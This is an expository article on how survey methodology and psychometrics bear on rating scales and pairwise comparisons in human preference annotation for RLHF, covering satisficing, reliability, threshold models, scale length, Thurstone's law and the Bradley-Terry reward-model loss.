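# Survey Methodology and Psychometrics in the Design of Rating Scales for AI Feedback

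## What annotators are asked, and why survey research bears on it

In preference annotation, people called annotators judge answers written by language models, either by choosing the better of two or by rating how good each one is. Developers train models on these judgments, and researchers use them to compare models. Annotators mostly work through a web form with fixed answer options, so the task is much like filling in a questionnaire. Survey researchers have run experiments on questionnaires since about 1940, and psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, have worked out what a score can and cannot mean. How much of this research applies to annotation depends on what annotators do.

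### One annotation session

An annotator opens a page that shows a user's request, for instance to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty, and one model's answer. She gives the answer an overall rating from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then answers yes/no questions about whether it ignores part of the request, states something false, or gives harmful advice. She evaluates a second answer to the same request in the same way. Finally, she sees both answers side by side and picks the better one, often saying whether it is "much" or "slightly" better. Sometimes she can also choose a tie.

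The instrument is the whole form, including the question, instructions, answer options and layout. A score for one answer on its own is an absolute rating, and a choice between two answers is a pairwise comparison. Some projects use both formats, and others use only one. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators score each answer alone on points such as factual grounding and safety, then compare answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people only compared answers, using five options from "A much better" to "B much better". The questions came from their own ChatGPT histories.

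The developer then uses the annotators' choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The developer adjusts it until the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who are only testing a system don't need a reward model. They report the system's average rating or the share of comparisons it wins. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information, and some reduce even graded choices to a win or loss before training.

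Lambert calls the interface for collecting this feedback "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes in it affect users. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) uses the same phrase to describe what most survey researchers had long believed about questionnaires, and reviews the experiments that were proving them wrong.

### How people answer a question, and how it goes wrong

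Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described four steps in answering an attitude question, now usually called comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. The respondent (the person answering) works out what the question is about, searches memory for relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the options. People can skip steps or go back; reading the options may change what they think the question meant. Each step can fail in a different way, and all four kinds of failure occur in annotation.

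Comprehension fails when the annotator and the designer mean different things by a word. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something the user can act on.

Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to sampling. People recall only some of what they believe about a subject, and they give too much weight to what comes to mind first. An annotator can look back at the text on the screen but still has to keep two long answers in mind while choosing between them. She may remember a confident opening and forget the wrong dosage in the sixth paragraph. Lambert lists this kind of bias, in which the beginning of an answer has an outsized influence on the preference.

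Integration is the weighing of one consideration against another, and the weights can shift from day to day. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator rated the same neutral answer to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. They suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration the annotator has most in mind. Mapping can go wrong even when the judgment is settled. Two annotators may agree that an answer is decent but flawed, yet one rates it a 4 and the other a 6.

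People may also do the steps badly because they are not trying very hard. Survey researchers call this satisficing: giving an acceptable answer with less thought than the question needs. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought the idea into survey research in 1987 from the work of the economist Herbert Simon, and Krosnick gave it its standard form in 1991. In weak satisficing a respondent goes through all the steps carelessly, and so takes the first option that seems reasonable, or agrees with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing the respondent leaves out at least one step altogether, and may give every item the same score, say "don't know" to avoid thinking, or pick at random. Krosnick's formula relates the tendency to three conditions:

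p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The a's are weights. Ability and motivation are multiplied, so low motivation increases satisficing most when ability is also low. The expression is better read as showing the direction of each effect than as a literal probability, since its value can exceed 1. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, reviewed 141 articles that had used the theory and described the findings as mixed. Part of the reason is that researchers don't observe effort directly. They count symptoms, such as identical scores down a page, in different ways.

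Annotation has all three conditions for satisficing: long technical answers, annotators who may not know the subject, and pay that may or may not reward care. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one annotator scored a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt at 47 on one occasion and at 1 on another. The researchers take the 47 as a sign that the annotator had not read the reply properly. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) treats satisficing as a supplement to the four-step account, which had neglected motivation.

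A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the content. Some people favor the extremes, some avoid them, and some tend to agree or say yes, which is called acquiescence. Even a careful annotator can have a strong response style, and carelessness does not imply one. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* gives little support for linking such habits to kinds of people. No age or education group in it showed the same undesirable habit across all or nearly all of the surveys. This finding is about groups, so it leaves open how consistent any one person is.

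### Reliability, validity and the split-ballot experiment

Behind every rating or comparison researchers assume a latent quality, an unobserved value that the answer has and that the annotator's response reflects with some error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the response of annotator i to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

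Here μ_j is the true value of the item, and the other three terms are errors. The error β_j comes from the item itself, which may be ambiguous for everyone. The error ρ_i comes from the annotator's lasting tendencies, including response styles, and σ_ijt comes from temporary conditions, such as tiredness or a noisy room.

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing agree. Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, defines it as the share of variance in observed scores that true values account for. A direct way to check it is to ask people the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten of its participants repeat 75 comparisons in total after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29)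 where they had said "slightly better". With so few cases, this gap could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers still acted on it, keeping only the "much better" judgments for their reward model.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" could repeat every judgment perfectly and still not measure helpfulness as the designer understood it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check will detect this problem. High reliability alone therefore guarantees very little, though low reliability still limits how useful the data can be.

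Survey researchers test whether the wording or layout of a question changes the answers by running a split-ballot experiment, in which random groups get different versions. Tourangeau and Rasinski used three versions of a questionnaire to ask about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. The share of respondents who favoured the bill was 27.5% when the question came immediately after a block of questions on inflation, 12.5% when it came after neutral questions, and 8.8% when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. The block apparently led people to think the bill was meant to reduce inflation. With another unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the effect, which indicates that the problem arises at the comprehension step.

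### The case for treating annotation as a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argued that collecting labels for machine learning is close to running a web survey, and that people who do it should learn from survey researchers. They use "labelling" broadly, to cover both marking bicycles in photographs and comparing model answers. Like survey respondents, labellers see a prompt and a set of options, and the question may be one of fact (is there a bicycle?) or of opinion (which answer is more helpful?). In both settings, each response should capture what the person really judges, and the people responding should represent the population whose judgments matter.

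Eckman and colleagues derive hypotheses about labelling from survey research. Survey respondents seldom read instructions or click on definitions, so a labelling form should put its definitions in the question itself. Survey guides recommend wording at about the reading level of a thirteen-year-old, so labelling instructions should perhaps aim for that too. These are proposals more than findings, and Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that had tested the advice on wording with labellers. They did find support for some of their other hypotheses, such as an effect of the order in which labellers see items, but they describe large gaps in the evidence. They also acknowledge that practitioners may know more about survey research than their publications show.

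Two of the position paper's three authors are survey methodologists, who have a stake in whether survey research applies to annotation. The paper still describes fairly candidly how annotation differs from answering a survey, and these differences matter more than the similarities when using survey evidence.

### Where the analogy weakens

Annotators mostly judge something outside themselves, while surveys mostly ask people about their own opinions, behaviour and circumstances. The true value in the survey version of the equation above therefore belongs to the person, whereas in labelling, as Chew and colleagues stress, it belongs to the item. This makes some well-known survey errors much less of a concern in labelling. A respondent may forget how much television he watched last week, or misreport it to look better, but an annotator has the text in view and usually has less to hide. Other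 errors may take a different form. Krosnick reports that on some scales people assume the typical person sits in the middle, and so place themselves near the middle. An annotator isn't placing herself on the scale, but she might assume that the typical answer belongs in the middle. Many experiments on scale labels, midpoints and the tendency to agree asked people to rate their own attitudes, so their results need checking before anyone applies them to ratings of model answers.

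The difference shrinks when the judgment is a matter of taste or values, and Eckman and colleagues note that human feedback often aims at such personal opinions. In data from Chew and colleagues, whether labels seemed to reflect the items or the annotators depended on what counted as the true label. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and two months later reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four people are too few to estimate the variation between annotators precisely.

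People may also be asked questions on which they have no real view. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on some issues the same person's answers months apart were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that all annotation is like this. A choice between two concrete answers, one of them plainly better, probably rests on a stable preference, and they expect trouble mainly with values and contested topics. But in their most striking example, an annotator rated the same trivial exchange, "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attribute 25 of 44 such inconsistencies to the absence of any preference. They had picked those 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportion cannot be generalized to all ratings. The annotator may also have had a steady view of the greeting but not known where to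 place it on a 100-point scale.

Annotators also answer the same question again and again, whereas a survey asks many different questions once each. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each judged 400 pairs of answers on two questions, for a total of 80,000 judgments. Survey findings on fatigue could apply even more strongly to annotators, but practice could also make them better, and Eckman and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Findings about how people read a scale at first sight are less likely to apply, because by the four-hundredth pair an annotator has presumably settled on a private meaning for each option, regardless of its label. With hundreds of ratings from one person, an analyst can estimate that person's habits and correct for them, which most surveys don't allow.

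Surveys and labelling also differ in aim. A survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while labels are used to train a model that predicts labels for new items. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, describe this as the difference between estimating a population parameter and learning a function. A change of wording that raised every rating by half a point would bias a poll's average but preserve the order of the answers, so it would not harm a reward model trained on that order. Many survey experiments report such shifts in percentages or averages. Their findings bear directly on tests that publish an average rating, and less directly on training. For training, the dangerous errors are those that correlate with some feature of the answers, such as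 their length or position on the screen, because a reward model can learn the feature instead of the quality. The course lists as an open question which aspects of labelling are different enough to need new frameworks.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Because the analogy is uneven, the source of a piece of advice matters. Mathematical theories of rating and comparison specify the conditions under which people's answers measure quality, but they cannot establish that annotators meet those conditions. Split-ballot experiments can show that a change in the form caused a change in the answers, so they are the best evidence on scale length, labels and midpoints, though the doubt about self-ratings still applies. Marking school essays by comparison is closer to annotation because the judges repeatedly assess other people's writing, but those judges are often teachers with a shared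 idea of good work that annotators may lack.

Surveys in several countries can show that groups use the same scale differently, but less easily why. Interviews about draft questions reveal misreadings that can't be seen in the numerical data, but they don't show how common each misreading is. Audits of published research record what researchers do, not whether it works. Experiments on annotators themselves, and on AI judges (language models that rate answers in place of people), do not depend on the analogy between annotators and survey respondents. They can also measure how a change in the rating form affects the model trained on the answers, which opinion polls cannot do.

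## Theory of ratings: how a judgment becomes a number

Psychometricians use a threshold model to describe the mapping step, in which an annotator turns her opinion of an answer into a 3 or a 4. They treat latent quality as a continuous line that she has divided into intervals, one for each point on the scale. The boundaries between the intervals are her thresholds.

### The threshold model

Let θ_j be the latent quality of answer j, ε the noise in a single judgment, and τ_r,k the k-th threshold of rater r. The rater picks category k when

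τ_r,k−1 < θ_j + ε ≤ τ_r,k

A five-point scale has four thresholds, because the bottom category has no lower limit and the top category has no upper limit. Quality has no natural unit, so analysts usually set its average across answers to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

Suppose a lenient rater has thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1, a strict rater has them at −1, 0, 1 and 2, and there is no noise in their ratings. The lenient rater gives a 4 to an answer of quality 0.5, which lies between his third and fourth thresholds. The strict rater gives a 4 to an answer of quality 1.5, which lies between her third and fourth thresholds. The two answers get the same rating, although the second is better by one standard deviation. If either person had rated both answers, the better one would have received the higher rating, 5 against 4 from the lenient rater and 4 against 3 from the strict one.

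Noise blurs the boundaries between ratings. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lenient rater gives the first answer a 4 about 68% of the time, a 3 about 16%, and a 5 about 16%.

The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima turned this idea into the graded response model in 1969, and researchers now fit it to AI judges. In *AGORA* (2026), the probability that judge j gives a rating of at least k is a logistic (S-shaped) function of α_jθ − β_j,k. The β's set the judge's thresholds, and the discrimination α_j measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality, θ. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) derives the same model from a noisy inner impression and a set of cut points. The scale of the noise is 1/α, so higher discrimination means less noise.

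### Lenient, strict and extreme raters

Many differences between raters come down to moving or stretching a common set of thresholds:

τ_r,k = c_r + s_r t_k

Here t_k is the typical position of threshold k. A positive c_r raises all the thresholds and makes the rater strict, while a negative one makes the rater lenient. The stretch s_r determines how often the rater uses the end categories. If the typical thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a rater with c_r = 0 and s_r = 0.5 has thresholds of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and uses the end categories often. A rater with c_r = 0 and s_r = 2 has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and rarely uses the end categories. An answer of quality 0.9 gets a 4 from the typical rater, a 5 from the rater with s_r = 0.5 and a 3 from the rater with s_r = 2. If quality has a standard normal distribution, these raters give the top rating to about 7%, 23% and 0.1%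 of answers, respectively.

Not every statistical model captures both differences. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model for ratings of summaries by people and by AI judges:

log [P(c+1) / P(c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

This is the log odds of the higher of two neighbouring categories. It depends on the summary's quality θ_i, the rater's severity ρ_r, the difficulty δ_d of scoring well on dimension d, and a threshold τ_c. Each rater has a single severity, and all raters in a group share the thresholds, so the model can represent a strict rater but not one who favours extremes. Separate thresholds for each rater, as in *AGORA*, allow for both, but an analyst needs enough ratings from each rater to estimate them.

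More elaborate versions add response styles but still simplify. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that a rater's severity, which analysts typically treat as constant, may change during a session or depend on what the rater has just seen. All these models also need some overlap in the answers that raters score. If two people rate entirely different answers, high scores from one of them could mean leniency or better answers, and the ratings alone can't show which. Survey researchers have developed corrections for differing thresholds, and some of these corrections require everyone to score the same fixed descriptions.

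### When averaging is defensible

One person's ratings are at least ordinal, meaning her 4 is better than her 3. On an interval scale the steps are also equal, so going from 2 to 3 adds as much quality as going from 4 to 5. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew this distinction in 1946 and held that, strictly speaking, averaging requires interval data, though he granted that people who broke this rule often got useful results. The threshold model requires only that the thresholds be in order, so they can be any distance apart.

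The spacing between points on the scale can change which system wins. Suppose model A's two answers both get a 3, while model B's get a 2 and a 5. B has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. But if raters give a 2 to any answer with a serious factual error, the step from 2 to 3 may represent three times as much quality as the step from 3 to 4 or from 4 to 5. In that case, relative to a 3, B gains two units of quality on one answer and loses three on the other, so A is better on average.

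Comparing the share of each model's answers rated at least 2, at least 3, and so on up the scale shows whether a result depends on spacing. If one model is ahead or level at every cut-off, no renumbering that keeps the categories in order can put its average behind. In the example, B is ahead at 4 and 5 but behind at 3, so its lead depends on the numbers attached to the categories. When each model is ahead at some cut-offs, it is better to report the whole distribution than to rely on the average.

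Averaging also assumes that leniency does not favour one system. If a lenient rater sees mostly model A, A's average score rises. Random assignment turns such differences into noise, and they largely cancel when every rater judges both models.

A Rasch analysis is meant to recover an interval scale from ordinal answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this with a ten-question instrument on hateful comments. In the Rasch tradition the data have to fit the model, and thresholds in the wrong order suggest that the categories are not working as intended. The equal units come from the model's assumptions about how people respond, so they are only as trustworthy as the model's fit to the data.

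### Why finer scales bring shrinking gains

Rating on a scale is a form of rounding, which loses information. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, studied this loss in the digital transmission of signals and calculated where to cut a normally distributed signal into a given number of levels to minimize the mean squared error. For five levels, the cuts fall at about ±0.38 and ±1.24 standard deviations. Each level takes the average value of the signals within it, so when the signal has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is the share of variance lost, and the correlation between the rounded and original values is √(1 − error).

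| Categories | Variance lost, best cuts | Variance lost, best evenly spaced cuts | Correlation with the original, best cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.99 |

Doubling the number of categories removes roughly 70% of the remaining error, but a five-point scale already loses only 8% of the variance. The third column shows that people who average ratings lose almost nothing by numbering the categories 1 to 7 instead of using the best possible scheme, provided the thresholds are evenly spaced at a suitable width.

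Real raters may place their thresholds much less usefully. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested AI judges on scales of 1–5 and 1–10 and found scores crowded near the top, with frequent ties. A seven-point scale on which nearly every answer gets a 6 or a 7 is in practice close to a two-point scale. *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability* (Bandalos and Enders, 1996) found in simulations that reliability was higher when the distribution of ratings resembled that of the underlying trait. The largest gains from adding points to the scale had occurred by the time it had five or seven.

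### What simulations assume about raters

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, simulated answers to a 30-question questionnaire with two to nine options per question. They varied the correlations between questions from 0.2 to 0.9 and the sample size from 50 to 500 respondents. Reliability and validity rose with the number of options, but hardly at all from seven onwards. The researchers recommended four to seven options. Their figures are for a whole questionnaire, so they don't carry over directly to an annotator, who usually gives one overall rating.

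Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, used the threshold model to simulate scales of 2 to 100 points, with one or three questions. They measured how well the ratings reproduced the order of the true values. When noise did not depend on scale length, accuracy improved quickly up to about four to six points and levelled off between five and ten, and longer scales were no less accurate.

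They then let the noise grow with the number of points, as it would if people struggled to tell a 63 from a 64. Accuracy now peaked at seven points when noise grew slowly, five when it grew at a medium rate and four when it grew quickly. At the medium rate, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 on a two-point scale to 1.0 on a twenty-point scale, where it was as large as the spread of true quality. Using three questions improved accuracy but did not change the best length.

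The two simulations therefore disagree only slightly. Lozano and colleagues also warn against offering more options than people can tell apart, but they did not make extra options harder to use in their simulation. Sun and colleagues did, and the optimum they found depends on how fast they assumed this difficulty grows, which only experiments on people can establish. Their simulated raters also all share the same evenly spaced thresholds, so none is lenient, strict or drawn to the extremes.

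An older simulation, *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985), used pairs of raters, which is closer to annotation. It fixed how often the two raters agreed exactly and varied the scale from 2 to 100 points. With 60% exact agreement, reliability was 0.54 at seven points and 0.59 at 100. This setup strongly favours long scales, because raters must be far more precise to give the same number 60% of the time on a 100-point scale than on a seven-point one. The gain was still small, which is fairly strong evidence against expecting much from very fine scales.

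### More raters or more scale points

The reliability figure in that simulation is an intraclass correlation, a standard measure for several raters scoring the same items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat each score as an overall mean plus an item effect, a rater effect and leftover error. For one rater, the version that measures absolute agreement comes to

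ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

Unlike ordinary correlation, this intraclass correlation is lower when raters differ in leniency. Suppose the lenient and strict raters from the earlier example rate four answers, of quality −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The lenient rater gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the strict rater gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their scores correlate perfectly, but the intraclass correlation is 0.77. The lower figure is the relevant one when different people rate different answers. If the same people rate everything and only the ranking matters, the rater variance is harmless.

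Averaging over k raters leaves the item variance alone and divides the other two variances by k. The result is the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

R is the reliability of one rater and R_k that of the average of k raters. If R is 0.4, averaging two raters gives 0.57, three gives 0.67, five gives 0.77 and ten gives 0.87. These gains also shrink as raters are added, but they are much larger than those from refining the scale. If the 0.4 comes from a five-point rating with well-placed thresholds, then by Max's figures seven points would raise it to just over 0.41 and an infinitely fine scale to about 0.43, even if nobody found the finer scale harder to use. Extra points are nearly free, while three raters cost three times as much as one, so it makes sense to use five or seven points and spend money on raters. A developer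 can't tell from the formula whether to buy second opinions on old answers or single ratings of new ones.

Data from Li and colleagues show how well the Spearman-Brown formula can work. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items from 0 to 5, and their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.957. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.92 for half the panel, and the observed values were 0.90 for the six men and 0.93 for the six women.

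Reliability also depends on the items, because the formula includes item variance. Six AI judges had a panel reliability of 0.944 on the same pooled items, but only 0.573 on the summaries and 0.632 on open-ended answers. The pool mixed very different tasks, some with clear right answers, and Li and colleagues call the high overall figure a reliability illusion. Similarly, reliability measured on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers is weak evidence of how well raters can separate two good ones.

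### A measurement model for labelling

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. In the labelling equation from Chew and colleagues, this assumption can hold for the annotator's lasting tendencies (ρ_i) and temporary lapses (σ_ijt), but not for the item's error (β_j), which all annotators share. If they all mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the intraclass correlation will count their shared mistake as real quality. The analyst needs an outside standard of truth to separate β_j from the true value μ_j, because both belong to the item and ratings alone can't distinguish them.

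The equation describes a position on a continuous line, and a second formula converts that position into a probability of choosing the correct label. For ratings, thresholds would make this conversion. Chew and colleagues point to ordered models that use such thresholds, although their own data consist of unordered labels.

Their main departure from classical test theory is to let the truth differ between annotators:

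μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The term δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i reads item j. An annotator who is harsh about everything has a large ρ_i, while one who objects only to jokes about religion has a large δ_ij on those jokes. Averaging removes both, which is sensible for a question of fact but discards real opinions when the question is whether something is offensive.

Chew and colleagues tested which picture suited their data by analysing whether annotators accepted one another's labels for the 500 sentence pairs. Reviewers accepted about 90% of the labels. Acceptance varied with the reviewer's strictness (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale), the item (0.97), and the particular combination of labeller and reviewer (0.48), but hardly with the labeller alone (0.13). The researchers took the combination effect as a sign that annotators held different but coherent readings,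 and concluded that individual truths fitted the task better than a single one.

That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. Differences between items were nearly as large as differences between reviewers. The four annotators formed only 16 pairings of annotator and reviewer, and in four of these people reviewed their own labels, so some of the effect may just be people approving their own work. Chew and colleagues note that a shared shortcut, such as judging by overlapping words, would produce the same pattern. Their comparison of ambiguous and clear items is stronger evidence. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the labels themselves. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on those items (an odds ratio of 0.68), as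 we would expect if they disagreed with others but remained sure of their own reading.

The equation has no separate term for the form on which people record their judgments. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models and varied the form as well. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, which differed, for example, in whether tweets came singly or in batches of six. Median agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design but 0.76 between designs, a difference that repeating a single design would not have revealed.

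## Theory of comparisons: Thurstone's law and its descendants

A rating depends on the impression an answer makes and on the thresholds that turn this impression into a number. An annotator who picks the better of two answers needs only the impressions. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn such choices into measurements, and the formula developers use to train reward models is closely related to his.

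### Thurstone's law

People who repeatedly compare the same two handwriting samples sometimes contradict themselves. Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, explained this by supposing that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time. The impressions vary around an average, the sample's scale value S, with a standard deviation σ that he called its discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous sample, such as beautiful writing in an unfamiliar script, has a larger σ. On each occasion, the person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression.

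If the impressions follow normal distributions, so does the difference between them, and A wins whenever the difference is above zero:

P(A beats B) = Φ[(S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same comparison. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used the relation in reverse, to get from an observed share of wins to a distance:

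S_A − S_B = x_AB √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here x_AB is the normal quantile of the share, which is 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about 1 for 84%.

The law has more unknowns than observations when every pair has its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases. Case II replaces the single judge of Case I with a group, and each later case keeps the earlier assumptions and adds one.

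| Case | Assumption | Where it could fail in annotation |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs | Some pairs are much more alike than others |
| II | Many people judge each pair once, and their impressions are normally distributed | Annotators fall into opposing camps |
| III | r is zero | One answer affects how the other looks |
| IV | Dispersions differ only slightly | Some answers are far more ambiguous than others |
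| V | Dispersions are equal | Any difference in ambiguity |

The correlation r between a judge's impressions of two samples can be positive, because a generous mood improves the judge's opinion of both, or negative, because an unusually good sample makes the other look worse. Thurstone expected both effects to be small for complex material such as handwriting. In Case V, a correlation that is the same for every pair changes only the unit of measurement, but correlations that differ between pairs can distort the scale.

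Case V reduces the law to S_A − S_B = √2 × x_AB, with σ as the unit. Thurstone considered it good enough for coarse scaling but warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. He showed why in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, with three samples whose dispersions grow by half at each step. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B equally often. Case V would treat the two distances as equal, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. An annotation project that mixes arithmetic problems with poems probably has the same problem, because people's impressions of a poem vary more.

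### Three answers on one line

Suppose annotators compare three answers many times. A beats B in 69% of comparisons, B beats C in 69%, and A beats C in 84%. The corresponding normal quantiles are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which give the distances between the answers in standard deviations of the difference. If C is at 0, then B is at 0.5 and A is at 1.0. The distance from A to C equals the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C, so all three answers fit on one line.

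The third result is a test because it could have turned out differently. Under Case V, ten answers have nine unknown distances but form 45 pairs, which leaves 36 such tests. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone stressed that the law's results can contradict one another even though its unit is purely subjective.

If A beats C in only 69% of comparisons, the direct distance between them is 0.5, but the distances from A to B and from B to C still add up to 1.0. This discrepancy could be due to chance. It is about one standard error with 20 comparisons per pair, a little over two with 100, and more than four with 400. Unequal dispersions could explain part of a real discrepancy. If B made the same impression every time while A and C varied equally, A would beat C in 76% of comparisons. The figure would fall to 69% only if either A or C were almost free of variation too. A more likely explanation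 is that the annotators were not judging a single quality. They may have preferred A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its clarity, and then had to weigh accuracy against clarity when they compared A with C.

This result does not change the order of the three answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the rate at which A beats C must be at least as high as the higher of those two rates. A rate of 69% for A over C just meets the condition, 60% would break it, and anything below 50% would create a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

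### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published another model of comparisons in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

An item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. If u is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

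P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

and so the log-odds of a win, log[P / (1 − P)], equal u_A − u_B.

Thurstone's account of varying impressions also leads to the Bradley-Terry model if the noise in each impression follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every item. The difference between two impressions then follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore the logistic counterpart of Case V and shares its assumption of equal dispersions. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents the model alongside Thurstone's formula with unequal variances, which can assign a larger variance to an answer that people find hard to judge.

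In the example, a 69% win rate has log-odds of 0.80. Two such steps add up to 1.60, or a win rate of 83%, close to the observed 84%, which has log-odds of 1.66. The logistic model fits almost as well as the normal one. Even if the other two win rates were known exactly, it would take roughly ten thousand comparisons of A with C to tell the models apart.

To get a reward model, the developer replaces the separate score u for each item with a function r(x, y), which a neural network computes from the request x and the answer y. If an annotator preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the model gives that choice the probability

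1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

Treating the choices as independent, the developer multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole dataset. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

Loss = Σ log(1 + e^−[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

This is the standard reward-model loss, which Lambert also derives, so minimizing it is the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. For the pair with a 69% win rate, the average loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.75 when they differ by 2. It reaches its minimum of 0.62 when they differ by 0.8, the observed log-odds.

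When a pair is compared only once, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the winner's score moves further above the loser's. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this situation with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, each answer is typically compared only once, so N answers get N/2 comparisons. A reward model can still learn from such data because it scores features that many answers share. But because no answer is compared with two others, the data can't be used to check whether three answers fit on a line.

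Sun, Shen and Ton also offer an interpretation of the formula for many annotators. They assume each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each answer and would always make the same choice, so the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the pair. In Thurstone's Case I, it comes from one person's changing impressions. A 69% win rate could therefore mean that every annotator wavers or that 31% of them firmly prefer the other answer, and one judgment per pair isn't enough to tell which.

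### What comparisons remove and what they cannot supply

The lenient and strict raters described earlier gave the same rating to answers of different quality. If each of them compared the two answers without noise, both would choose the better one. Leniency and a preference for extreme ratings don't affect the choice, because neither changes which answer a rater finds better. Thresholds matter again if the form offers "much better" and "slightly better", or a tie, since each annotator must then decide how big a difference deserves each label. Fang and colleagues list extensions of the model for ties and graded comparisons.

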